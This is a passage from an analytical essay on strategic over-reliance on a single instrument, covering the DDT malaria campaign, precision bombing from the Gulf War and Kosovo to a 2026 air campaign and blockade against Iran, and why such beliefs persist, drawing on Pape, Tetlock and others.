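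This makes the DDT campaign an odd example of over-reliance, because DDT often worked for as long as people used it. The planners' mistake was thinking they could stop using it. They had planned the spraying far better than the search for the last few patients and their treatment, and Nájera and colleagues write that nobody had a clear idea of how to organise that search. The programme had also come to depend on a single donor. The United States provided more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria fund until it stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should control it with whatever means they had.

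In the planners' defense, they had foreseen resistance. Greek mosquitoes had shown it by 1951. The UNICEF official of 1955 warned that it appeared where spraying had gone on for more than six years, and said the world therefore had to act quickly. It makes sense to use an insecticide heavily if it is going to stop working. That justifies the hurry and the large budget, but it is a poor reason for neglecting drugs and research, which the world would need if mosquitoes became resistant before the job was done.

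They can also point to the people who no longer had malaria. Of the 143 countries that had malaria in 1950, 37 were free of it by 1978, according to *From malaria control to eradication* (Mendis, Rietveld and colleagues, 2009). Scholtens and colleagues found that more than a third of the population once at risk was living in malaria-free areas by the early 1970s. That is a huge achievement, and neither the submarine campaign nor sanctions, on any plausible count, had a comparable success. WHO's later victory over smallpox showed that eradication was not a foolish aim in itself. Nájera and colleagues add that most of the gains against malaria came in places that already had working control programmes, which suggests that DDT worked best with such support.

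The largest gap was in Africa. *Malaria eradication in Mexico* notes that the "global" programme left out sub-Saharan Africa, where about 90 percent of the world's cases and deaths occurred. Specialists had said in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria there. A plan that used several methods might still have done some good. *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa* (2015) argues that the approaches WHO adopted after the programme collapsed were already available to WHO in the 1950s.

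Only some of these cases meet all four tests of over-reliance. Sanctions are the hardest to judge because they are a habit of many governments rather than one plan.

| Test | Submarines, 1917 | New Look | Sanctions | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome hinged on one instrument | Yes | Mostly, for deterring a major war | Sometimes | Yes |
| Confidence exceeded the evidence | Yes, about the British response | Unclear | Yes, where governments expected them to work alone | Yes, about how soon spraying could stop |
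| Alternatives lost out | Partly: the army kept most resources, but Germany gave up American neutrality | Yes, especially the army | Varies | Yes: drainage, drugs and research |
| No fallback | Nearly: only the war on land | Largely, for small wars | Varies; force often followed | Largely: weak surveillance after spraying |

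## Has precision bombing changed the answer?

In 1941 most British night bombers came nowhere near their targets. By 1991 an American pilot could use a laser to guide a bomb into a chosen building, and stealth aircraft could reach it largely undetected by radar. Airmen had blamed many earlier disappointments on poor aim and heavy losses, so it was reasonable to ask whether bombing would do better once those problems had mostly gone.

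### Warden and the Gulf War

Colonel John Warden thought precision bombing would change the answer. In the late 1980s he led a US Air Force directorate that looked for new ways to use air power in a conventional war. He pictured an enemy country as five concentric rings, with the leaders at the centre. Around them came essentials such as fuel and electricity, then transport, then the population, and finally the armed forces. Armies usually had to fight their way in from the outside, but aircraft could start in the middle. Warden argued that killing the leaders or cutting their communications would leave the country unable to direct its forces, which he called "strategic paralysis".

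His theory resembles the industrial web theory of the 1930s, with leaders and their telephones as the targets instead of ball bearings. It has a similar weakness, because a government may have deputies ready, just as a factory may have spare stock.

American planners used Warden's approach in the 1991 campaign to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Hindustan Times' *U.S. and Israeli Military Campaign Tests Limits of Air Power* recounts that 38 days of air strikes came before a ground war of only four days. Many people concluded that accurate bombing had at last become decisive.

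The 1991 Gulf War was weaker evidence for Warden's theory than it looked. Fewer than one in ten bombs were guided, and many fell on Iraqi troops, the outermost of Warden's rings. The United States also tried to kill Saddam Hussein from the air, but he survived, put down revolts that spring and ruled until a ground invasion in 2003. Some of President George H. W. Bush's officials had not wanted to replace the whole regime, so its survival doesn't clearly disprove the theory either.

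### When does bombing make a government give in?

Robert Pape, who later recounted the sanctions cases, examined more than thirty air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He wanted to know when bombing persuades a government to concede while it could still fight on. He wrote the value of continued resistance, R, as a sum:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

B is what the government hopes to gain by resisting, and p(B) is its chance of gaining it. C is the harm it could suffer by resisting, and p(C) is the chance of suffering that harm. A government should give in when R falls below zero. Punishment raises C or p(C), while denial lowers p(B).

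Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a province at 100 and thinks it has a 60 percent chance of keeping it. It also thinks it has a 90 percent chance of suffering bombing damage equal to 40 on the same scale.

At the start: 100 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.9 = 24, so it resists.

If the bombing becomes certain: 100 × 0.6 − 40 × 1 = 20, so it still resists.

If bombing cripples the government's army and halves its chance of keeping the province to 0.3, the expected value of holding out is 100 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.9 = −6, so the government gives in.

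Accurate weapons help most with denial, because they can hit tanks and bridges. They may even weaken punishment, since they kill fewer civilians. The sum also suggests why it is so hard to bomb leaders into giving up power. If the demand threatens their rule and perhaps their lives, B is very large. If B is raised to 1,000 in the last line, R is 264, even though the army is still crippled.

Pape found that punishing civilians rarely worked and that denial sometimes did. He found no case where attacks on leaders had succeeded. In Vietnam, American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed against a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. Bombing was much more effective in 1972 because North Vietnam had launched a conventional offensive that depended on fuel and roads.

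These findings depend on how Pape coded his cases, and some of his choices are open to challenge. He attributes Japan's surrender in 1945 mainly to its leaders' loss of hope that they could defend the home islands. Someone who thinks the atomic bombs decided it would count the same case as a success for punishment. He also credits denial in the Gulf War because Iraq offered to withdraw before the ground attack began. But that offer had conditions, Bush rejected it, and a huge army was waiting at the border, which Iraq had reason to fear for more than the bombing alone.

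A list of bombing campaigns also leaves out governments that gave in to the threat of bombing before any bombs fell, so Pape may underestimate how often air power coerces. But recoding Japan as a success for punishment would add little to the case for precision bombing, because that success took two nuclear weapons.

### Kosovo

On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, whose president, Slobodan Milošević, was driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. NATO's leaders had agreed to two days of strikes because they expected him to give in, according to the historian Peter Caddick-Adams in *Lessons in the limits of airpower* (Engelsberg Ideas). The campaign lasted 78 days. Milošević accepted NATO's terms on 3 June without an invasion, and the military historian John Keegan, who had been sceptical until then, wrote that this proved "a war can be won by airpower alone".

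Caddick-Adams, who had been NATO's official historian in the region, thought Keegan was wrong. He argued that Milošević gave in because NATO was threatening to send ground troops. The Kosovo Liberation Army, a separatist militia, was also fighting his forces on the ground.

Others stress the loss of Russian support. Russia had opposed the bombing, and Milošević could hope that it would get him better terms. But in early June the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade with Finland's president to present terms that NATO accepted, which left Milošević with no powerful ally to wait for.

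The timing can't settle the argument, because all three pressures were growing in the last weeks. President Clinton had said at the start that he did not intend to send troops to fight, but by late May the allies were openly discussing an invasion. NATO's aircraft had also begun attacking Serbia's electricity supply. The three explanations are also not really independent, because without the bombing Russia would have had little reason to press Milošević, and he would have had less reason to expect an invasion.

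Kosovo is still the best case for coercion from the air, since NATO itself fought almost entirely with aircraft. But Milošević gave up only control of a province. He stayed in office until October 2000, when he fell after an election defeat and street protests. Caddick-Adams points out that the bombing also failed to protect the people it was meant to help, because it did not stop the expulsions.

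### Iran: two sets of aims

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Israel killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Ifri's *Fury from the Skies*, a French study published that May, traces the plan to an Israeli preference for eliminating opponents and to overconfidence after recent successes, including the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. It attributes less influence to the classic air theorists, but killing the leaders first to paralyse the state is very close to Warden's idea.

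President Trump's stated aims were broad. On 28 February he told Iranians to "take over your government" when the campaign was finished. *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) quotes these words as evidence that regime change was a goal. On 6 March he demanded unconditional surrender and the selection of acceptable leaders.

American defence officials described a much smaller war. On 3 March Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told Congress that the war's objectives were "scoped and reasonable" and concerned Iran's offensive forces. When members asked why it had begun by killing Khamenei, he said, "Those are Israeli operations." Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed four aims, reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*: to destroy Iran's air force, its navy, and its missile and drone factories, and to severely reduce its ability to launch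 missiles. By 1 December, according to *TRAMP PRELOMIO, NEMA VIŠE DOGOVORA!* in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, Trump was saying that he had never advocated regime change and that Israel had wanted it.

The verdict depends on which aim is judged. Bombs can destroy ships and launchers, but the plan to change the government depended on Iranians rising up, and the American military had not promised to arm them or give them air cover. On 7 March Trump also ruled out bringing in Kurdish fighters from Iraq. He left open the use of ground troops, though the White House had said a few days earlier that they were not part of the plan.

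### What the bombing did

According to Ifri, the two air forces flew nearly 19,000 sorties and struck about 24,000 targets before a ceasefire on 8 April. Its study judged the results for each aim separately. The middle column below shows the kind of task each aim involved.

| Aim | Task | Ifri's verdict in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the regime | Replace a government | Failed |
| Dismantle the nuclear programme | Destroy capability | Partial success |
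| Dismantle ballistic missile capability | Destroy capability | Partial success |
| Destroy the navy | Destroy capability | Largely achieved |
| Disrupt Iran's allied armed groups | Destroy capability | Failed |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz (added during the war) | Coerce, or take control | Not achieved |

Bombing was most effective against ships, which are hard to hide, and less effective against missiles. In May, participants in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* said that 70 percent of Iran's missile force was still intact. Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the campaign, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026).

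Iran's nuclear programme showed another limit of accurate bombs. Ifri reported that 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained hidden in several facilities. In November Western officials thought much of the stockpile was probably deep inside a mountain near Natanz, and Iran was refusing to admit inspectors while the war continued. Caddick-Adams had already written after the 2025 strikes that people on the ground would have to check what the bombs had done.

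The leadership recovered quickly and was certainly not paralysed. An 88-member assembly named Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him in early March, and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, kept fighting. On 6 March, before the announcement, Pape had warned that bombing stirs up nationalism and usually produces a more hard-line leader. In November, an unnamed European official told Reuters that the war had consolidated power around Iran's most hard-line figures, though this was one official's reading of intelligence.

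Iran also hurt its opponents without beating their air forces. It used drones and missiles to make the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, too dangerous for most ships. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (July 2026), by Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco, argues that the United States had a detailed plan for a war of destruction but no serious plan for this war of disruption. American aircraft could strike across Iran from distant bases, but they needed to stay close to guard the strait. It is only 21 miles wide, and a drone from the Iranian coast could reach a tanker in minutes.

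The Americans tried escorting ships in the spring, but offered too little protection to persuade most shipping companies to leave the Gulf. Saudi Arabia refused to let them use its bases and airspace. According to ChinaTalk's participants, only two merchant ships left, while about 900 large vessels stayed. The escort mission was a joint task that needed warships, close air cover and allies, and it got much less preparation than the bombing.

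### Destroying, coercing and replacing

In CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*, Pape said that states had tried to topple regimes with air power alone for over a century and that "it has never worked". He added that precise targeting is "so mesmerizing, you don't see the long war coming".

American aircraft helped to overthrow governments in Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya in 2011, but they relied on local fighters to take the ground. The Taliban eventually returned to power, and Libya split between rival governments. Grieco explained in March why combining aircraft with ground forces works. Aircraft make it dangerous for troops to gather, so they scatter, and scattered troops can't easily attack. An opposing ground force makes them gather again, and then the aircraft can hit them. Without opposing troops on the ground, a regime's forces can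 stay hidden and still control the streets.

The failures Pape cites may include fewer serious attempts than he suggests. He says governments have tried "over and over", but Ifri calls Iran the first full-scale test since 1945 of the claim that air power alone can topple a major regional regime. If Ifri is right, most of the earlier failures were smaller campaigns or had other aims, so they are weaker evidence that air power alone cannot do this. However, the Iran campaign also failed, even though it was large and skilful.

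Schmitt (2026) calls air power "both essential and insufficient" in *Strategic Attack on Iran*. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026), he argues that air power alone is unlikely to bring victory but is very useful for shaping or enabling a wider campaign. This argument fits Kosovo and the Gulf War well, but it is less helpful to a president who has no wider campaign.

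Advocates of air power often defend a different claim from the one Pape attacks. In the Mitchell Institute's *Aerospace Advantage*, David Deptula, a retired American air force general, argued that the Iran campaign had a coherent strategy with limited objectives, such as stopping Iran from getting nuclear weapons and destroying its long-range strike forces. Judged by Rubio's list, the campaign achieved a good deal, and its failure to replace the government is not evidence that the bombing was inaccurate.

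An October 2026 article accepts Pape's main point but still defends spending on air power. 凤凰网's *美媒：伊朗战争的真正教训* (2026), a Chinese summary that attributes the article to Foreign Policy, reports its argument that bombing is a poor way to force political surrender, especially from an opponent who disperses or goes underground. But armies trying to seize territory have to move in the open, where aircraft can destroy them. The article therefore recommends that the United States and its allies keep prioritizing air superiority, meaning enough control of the sky to attack freely and prevent the enemy from doing so. Felesteen's *الحرب على إيران تكشف محدود القوة الجوية الأميركية والإسرائيلية* attributes a very similar article to Justin Bronk, a British air power researcher, in Foreign Affairs.

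That is a sound case for buying aircraft to deter an invasion, but it would not have justified expecting them to bring about a new government in Tehran. Air superiority also has limits. Ifri found that the attackers never gained full control of the air over Iran, despite two earlier rounds of strikes on its defences, and that short-range weapons kept low altitudes dangerous.

### From bombs to a blockade

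When bombing did not reopen the strait, the United States turned to economic pressure. Trump announced a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, after talks in Islamabad failed. He suspended it on 18 June, when the two governments reached a memorandum meant to prepare for a peace agreement. According to Business Standard, both governments later rejected the memorandum and resumed striking each other. The blockade began again on 13 July, according to *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*, a report in the Russian magazine Эксперт.

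On 25 August, Rubio was telling allies that the United States was shifting from strikes to sanctions (Ravid, 2026, *Rubio tells allies U.S. shifting from strikes to sanctions on Iran*). The Treasury began an intensified sanctions campaign the same month. On 9 November, six days after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump called the war "effectively over" in military terms, but limited strikes and attacks on tankers continued.

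In Paris on 10 November, Rubio said economic pressure on Iran was so devastating that "there really is no need for major combat operations". Iran was still selling oil that it had shipped while the blockade was suspended. Once that oil was gone, he expected almost all of Iran's oil revenue to end, leaving less money for its nuclear programme and allied armed groups. National Herald's *Economic pressure on Iran makes major strikes needless, says Marco Rubio* noted that he offered no independent figures. Four diplomats said he told G7 ministers at the Paris meetings that pressure was a third option besides renewed war and a weak deal.

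There is good evidence that the pressure is hurting Iran. The Levant Files' *Battle of the Blockades Leaves Tehran Running Out of Time* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report from September, says that the blockade had kept Iran from exporting any oil by sea since July and that the country's foreign trade had fallen by 25 to 35 percent. Consumer prices rose 85.8 percent in the year to 21 November, according to official Iranian figures in The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’*. Avoiding major strikes also reduces the risk of Iranian reprisals against the Gulf states.

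It is harder to predict how Iran's leaders will respond. Bremer and Grieco reported in July that American intelligence analysts had concluded Iran could endure a blockade for at least 90 to 120 days. The second blockade passed 120 days on 10 November, and Iran still wanted it lifted before substantive talks could begin. The estimate was a minimum, so Iran had not held out longer than the analysts thought possible. But each government was acting as if time were on its side, according to *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a Reuters report of 17 November in Khaleej Times.

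On 1 December Trump called the blockade "100 percent effective" and said it would last "as long as we need" (RedState, *Trump's Message to Iran*, 2026). However, stopping ships is only a direct effect of the blockade, whose objective is to change what Iran does. Even RedState, which supports the president, thought Iran's rulers were probably eating well while ordinary people suffered.

By early December Iranian officials were threatening to break the blockade by force. The Iranian analyst Ahmad Zeidabadi took this as a sign that the blockade was "really beginning to have an effect". Trita Parsi, of the Quincy Institute in Washington, thought some in Tehran believed the country was not close to collapse. Both could be right. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat, had predicted in November that Iran would eventually escalate because it could not last. A blockade that works economically may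 therefore bring back the fighting it was meant to replace.

The United States combines the blockade with sanctions, naval protection for shipping and limited strikes, while Qatar and Pakistan have been trying to mediate. The sinking of Iran's navy presumably made the blockade easier to maintain. By the four tests, this plan depends less on one instrument than the attempt to change the regime from the air did.

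The strategy's main parts can still fail together because the blockade and the sanctions both depend largely on hardship persuading Iran's leaders to concede, as much of the bombing did. Governments have a poor record of winning major concessions through sanctions alone, and these leaders have already endured the deaths of many colleagues.

The two fallbacks, more bombing and a settlement, are also doubtful. Trump kept three aircraft carriers in the region in November and said American forces were "locked and loaded", but Reuters reported that he had held off from bombing partly because he was persuaded that more of it would not change the outcome. On 1 December he said he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form".

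## Why do such beliefs form and last?

Belief in bombing survived the Butt Report and Schweinfurt, and in 2026 it still shaped the plan to bring down Iran's government. Scholars have attributed such persistence to organisational interests, mistakes in weighing evidence, politicians' wish for easy victories, and the habit of measuring activity instead of results. All four explanations fit British bombing fairly well, so that case alone can't show which matters most. The submarine campaign of 1917 and the DDT programme are more useful because some of the explanations fit them badly.

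### The interests of the organisation

A military service that can win a war by itself has a stronger claim to money, prestige and independence than one that helps others to win. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen used theories of organisational behaviour and the balance of power to study how France, Britain and Germany prepared for war in the 1920s and 1930s. Carter (1998), in *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive*, summarises the organisational part as saying that armed forces tend to prefer attack because it reduces uncertainty, gives them the initiative, justifies a larger force and leaves them freer of civilian control.

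Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera made similar arguments about the disastrous offensives of 1914. Van Evera noticed that planners who admit the defender is stronger may still expect a sudden, violent blow to destroy its leadership, communications and morale, and so make it collapse. Warden's plan to strike the inner rings of an enemy state relied on much the same hope. Carl Builder, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Masks of War* (1989) that each American military service has its own personality, and that the air force's is tied to its aircraft and technology.

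On this account, belief should be strongest where a service's independence depends on it, and outsiders with nothing to gain should be harder to convince. The RAF fits the first prediction well. The government report of August 1917 that led to its creation predicted that bombing might become the main form of war, with armies and navies "secondary and subordinate". In the 1920s the army and navy opposed the new service, which led Trenchard to promise even more from bombing.

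The RAF also had warnings from inside. In 1937 Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, the head of Bomber Command, reported that he could not mount even a modest offensive against Germany without risking his entire force. In December 1938 he reported that his force was still deficient in almost every area. But four days before the war John Slessor, a future head of the RAF, was urging Britain to seize the initiative in the air, which he later admitted was wrong. Ludlow-Hewitt had never been popular with the Air Ministry, and Portal took over his command in April 1940.

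Other evidence counts against this explanation. Germany also had a separate air force, but built it mainly to work with the army. Carter notes that the United States, France and Britain all ended the First World War believing that defence had the advantage, so experience can override an organisation's preference for attack. Outsiders were not always harder to convince, either. Neither Cherwell, a scientist, nor Baldwin, a politician, needed an independent air force to make his career.

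Institutional self-interest only partly explains the submarine campaign. Holtzendorff spoke for the navy, which wanted a larger part in the war, but Hindenburg backed him even though success would have brought the army no particular credit. Self-interest explains WHO's reliance on DDT least well. WHO had no rival service to defeat, and an organisation that cared mainly about its own growth would have been unlikely to promise to finish most of the work in about eight years. WHO welcomed American money for malaria, but this was a much weaker motive than the RAF's fear of abolition.

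### Mistakes in weighing evidence

Biddle thinks the airmen's assumptions lasted mainly because of cognitive error and bias, although the airmen's own interests also contributed. People who already hold a theory tend to notice what fits it and explain away the rest.

The RAF's casualty forecast shows how such a belief can form. The planners based it on German aeroplane raids on Britain in the First World War, which caused 2,830 casualties in 27 raids, or about 105 per raid, and then allowed for deadlier bombs in future. They left out the other two sets of raids for which Carter gives totals. German airships caused 1,913 casualties in 52 raids, or about 37 per raid, and British airmen caused 2,589 in 242 raids on Germany, or about 11 per raid. Raids varied in size, so these averages are only a rough guide.

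They also made little of the evidence from Trenchard's own force in 1918 that defence against bombers could work. German fighters were interfering with his bombers, so he eventually had to use half of the force's flights to attack German airfields, and he needed fighters to escort the daylight raids. In its report to Parliament after the war, the RAF nevertheless praised the results and regretted that the fighting had ended before a new heavy bomber could reach Berlin. HistoryNet's review of Scot Robertson's history of RAF doctrine quotes his verdict that the service prepared its bombers on "supposition and hypothesis".

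Airmen had some evidence for their belief in bombing. After the first British raids of 1917, a group of Rhineland mayors asked their government to stop bombing Britain so that the British would stop bombing them. A believer could reasonably have seen this as a sign of weakening morale, though the mayors did not ask for an end to the war.

#### Tetlock's forecasters

The best evidence that people with one big theory judge badly comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked forecasts by 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. They made roughly 28,000 predictions between 1984 and 2003, according to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019). He asked, for example, whether a coup would remove the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* adds that he asked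 about subjects inside and outside each expert's field.

A typical question offered three outcomes, such as more of something, less of it or no change, and the expert gave each a probability. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events that a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Discrimination measures whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who always gives the long-run average can be well calibrated and still have no discrimination.

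On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they called 90 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that even a simple rule of assuming the recent past would continue produced better forecasts than theirs.

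How the experts thought mattered much more than what they believed. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between foxes, who know many little things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the study, the best foxes' forecasts explained 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7 percent. Hedgehogs did even worse inside their own field than outside it, possibly because their extra knowledge gave them more ways to defend the theory they already had.

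Hedgehogs also learned more slowly. Tetlock compared how far the experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far they should have, given the odds they had stated earlier. In *Expert Political judgment*, a second summary of the book, Collins reports that foxes moved about 59 percent as far as they should have and hedgehogs 19 percent. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

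Suppose, with invented numbers, that three planners are each 80 percent sure that bombing will break an enemy's morale. Each disappointing campaign is four times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. The odds in favour start at 4 to 1, so one failure should reduce them to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the planners adjust at the rates Tetlock found, their confidence goes like this:

| Failures so far | Full adjustment | Fox | Hedgehog |
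|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| 2 | 20% | 43% | 68% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 62% |

The hedgehog considers the evidence each time and becomes somewhat less confident, but after three failures still thinks the bombing will probably work.

In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq defended their forecasts when nobody found weapons of mass destruction. Some said the weapons would still turn up or had gone to Syria. Others said that overestimating the danger had been the right mistake to make. Airmen had made similar arguments after disappointing raids. Tetlock was studying forecasters, though, and a commander, unlike a forecaster, can change the plan. The Americans who added escort fighters after Schweinfurt were improving their bombing method as well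 as defending their belief in it.

Slow learning explains the submarine campaign less well, because Holtzendorff's forecast failed within six months, leaving little time for contrary evidence to accumulate. Snyder described a bias that better fits the desperate German leaders of January 1917, in which strategists who see no alternative come to think that what is necessary must also be possible. Carter suggests that this bias also led to the attempted airlift to the German army trapped at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43.

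Snyder's account of simplification is more useful for explaining the DDT case. Large organisations turn complicated ideas into simple rules so that they can teach them to everyone, and they tend to drop the exceptions. The malaria programme's officials could overlook local conditions without being especially attached to DDT, because their standard plan gave them little reason to ask about those conditions.

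### The demand for cheap victories

Politicians want wars that are short, cost little and spare their own soldiers. Posen argues that offensive plans appeal to them for this reason, and Carter adds that policymakers keep funding the organisations that promise low-cost victory. Anyone who proposes a long campaign with several military services and an uncertain result is therefore at a disadvantage, even if their forecast is more accurate.

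Tetlock saw that television tends to select confident experts. A producer can invite one expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia faces a coup, or another who lists the pressures on both sides and expects little change. Tetlock thought the producer would obviously choose the first, although the confident experts were on average worse forecasters. Selection can skew advice in this way without anyone being dishonest. If a hundred officers hold a range of views about bombers and a minister promotes the ten most hopeful, the minister will soon hear mostly hopeful advice.

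If demand sustains a belief, leaders should lose interest when using the instrument leads to heavy losses, and sometimes they do. Carter points to Somalia in the 1990s, where the loss of American helicopters led the United States to reconsider its policy and withdraw. But unexpected losses can also lead a government to escalate, either to avenge them or to win something that would justify them.

This explanation fits DDT very well. Spraying was supposed to cost governments a lot for some years and little after that, which is easier to sell than paying for drainage, drugs and clinics forever. The explanation also accounts for the views of outsiders such as Baldwin and Cherwell better than the RAF's interests do, since Britain badly wanted to avoid another war in the trenches. But it doesn't fit the German chancellor of 1917, who had held the submarines back because he feared war with the United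 States. Most of the pressure on him came from military leaders, and his political judgement had been the main obstacle to their plan.

### Figures that stand in for results

Planners can often measure an intervention's activity sooner than its effects. A bomber force can count flights and tons of bombs on the evening of a raid, but may not learn for years what the raid did to the enemy's will to fight. Planners fill their reports with the early numbers and begin to treat them as the result. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes a related problem in which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

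Air forces may be especially prone to this. Carter points out that an army that stops short of its objective still holds the ground it has taken, whereas an aircraft that finds its target covered by fog has gained nothing. A ground commander can therefore follow progress on a map. An airman has no equivalent, so one who wants to show progress has a strong reason to count the bombs dropped.

The submarine campaign is the clearest example. Holtzendorff based his argument on shipping tonnage because he could measure it, unlike British willingness to ration bread. The navy then met its tonnage target almost exactly, but Britain kept fighting.

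The DDT campaign in Ceylon is evidence against this explanation. Health officials there counted malaria cases, a measure very close to the outcome they wanted, rather than sprayed houses, and they still stopped spraying too soon. Figures can also weaken a belief. Butt's analysis of photographs weakened belief in night bombing, and Blackett's calculations helped persuade Portal to send Liberators over the Atlantic. Measurement misleads planners when they have good figures for the effort but only opinions about the opponent's response.

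None of the four explanations accounts for all three campaigns. Political demand seems to best explain how a hopeful idea gets money, and slow adjustment to evidence best explains how it survives bad news. Both effects are stronger where a military service has an interest in the idea. Past spending also makes a plan harder to abandon. Biddle notes that by the time the war exposed the problems with bombing, Britain and the United States had invested so much that they saw little choice but to make it work.

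### Generalised friction

Even planners with no stake in an intervention may expect too much of it if their model of the world is too simple. According to the "generalised friction" argument, dramatic forecasts based on simple models usually fail, or come true later than expected, because they leave out opposition and unforeseen obstacles. The argument comes from a debate about forecasts of artificial intelligence, and its main example is the bomber.

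People in 1932 could have predicted that many clever people would look for a way to stop bombers, since every country with cities had a reason to, even though few could have predicted radar itself. Upsetting a military balance is also usually easier than preserving it.

Obstacles also matter where nobody is trying to create them. Many writers in 1960 expected space stations and colonies on Mars, but governments stopped paying for the journey. A forecast that depends on a long chain of events has many places to break, and a surprise is more likely to break the chain than to mend it. Suppose a plan seems 90 percent sure to work, but its authors have missed ten small obstacles, each of which they have an independent 95 percent chance of getting past. The real chance is

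0.9 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.54.

The nuclear chain reaction is an important exception to this argument. It too depended on a long series of steps, and some scientists wrongly doubted that it was possible. But physicists had a well-tested theory that left little room for surprises, and atoms do not adapt to what people do to them. Friction should therefore worry planners most when they face an opponent or rely on an untested theory, and airmen did both. The malaria planners had a better theory and no human enemy, but mosquitoes can evolve resistance.

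One objection is that this is just hindsight. Someone in 1932 could have argued with equal confidence that governments would spend heavily on better bombers and keep them ahead of any defence. The argument from friction would also have led people in the 1950s to expect an effective defence against long-range nuclear missiles, and nobody has yet built one that could reliably stop a large attack. This is a good objection to using friction to predict which side will win, but a weaker one to the narrower advice to lower one's confidence, because a planner who can't tell whether bombers or defences will improve faster shouldn't be certain about either.

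Another objection is that Baldwin turned out to be right. If we replace "bomber" with "nuclear missile", his claim describes the world since about 1960 rather well, because there is little protection against a large attack and governments rely mainly on the threat of retaliation. Tetlock has remarked that people tend to expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term, and the bomber is a good example.

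Only part of the airmen's thesis came true. Missiles can get through, but they have not made armies and navies obsolete, and nuclear powers have gone on fighting wars with both. Missiles also arrived nearly twenty years too late for an air force that had to fight in 1940, so even a correct forecast of them would have been a bad reason to neglect convoy escorts at the time.

Allowing for friction also guards only against overestimating what an intervention can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a new technology may go through a period of hype, when people think it works better than it does, and later a "trust gap", when it works better than they think. Harris similarly underestimated his crews in early 1944, when he insisted that they could not hit railway yards.

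### Hindsight and the missing successes

We know how the bombing, the submarines and the spraying turned out, which makes the planners easy to blame. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Betts treats strategic choices as gambles and warns against confusing what we know now with what strategists could have known beforehand. The outcome of a gamble doesn't prove whether it was sensible. Britain's decision to fight on alone in 1940 looks wise today, but the odds at the time were poor, and had Britain lost, historians might have called it reckless.

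Even if a careful plan has a 70 percent chance of success and a careless one 30 percent, the careless plan is only a little more than twice as likely to fail. Tetlock sets a demanding standard for critics, who must show that leaders misread the situation, that a better course was available, and that the leaders could have avoided the mistake by studying the information they had. People still disagree about whether Truman or Kennedy was at fault by this standard, even with the archives open.

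Carter adds that archives can mislead because they may preserve warnings that proved right and lose equally confident ones that proved wrong. A historian who finds one memo predicting the disaster may conclude that the planners ignored the truth, when they actually had a dozen conflicting memos and no way to choose between them. To show that belief in attack had overcome judgement, Carter requires evidence that the weaknesses were visible, that the organisation had a chance to consider them, and that it rejected reform anyway.

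Ludlow-Hewitt's reports largely meet this standard for the RAF, because they came from the head of Bomber Command before the war. Germany's failure to grasp how British fighters would use radar in 1940 does not meet it, because the Germans lacked the information. Holtzendorff's case falls in between, because Helfferich had challenged his statistics in time, but nobody in Berlin could have known how well Britain would ration food and expand cultivation.

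Historians write more about instruments that failed spectacularly than about those that worked without incident. Suppose 100 plans rely on one instrument and half of them succeed. If historians study 40 of the 50 failures and only 10 of the 50 successes, four fifths of the plans they study will have failed. A reader would conclude that such plans usually fail, although only half do. To judge whether relying on one instrument made failure more likely, the reader would also need to know how often plans with several instruments failed.

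The dates a case study covers can change its conclusion. Carter studied the Israeli air force from 1967 to 1973, starting just after its victory in the June 1967 war, and acknowledges that different boundaries could have led to different conclusions. A study that ended in the summer of 1967 would have shown that the air force relied on attack and won.

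## When is it right to stake a plan on one instrument?

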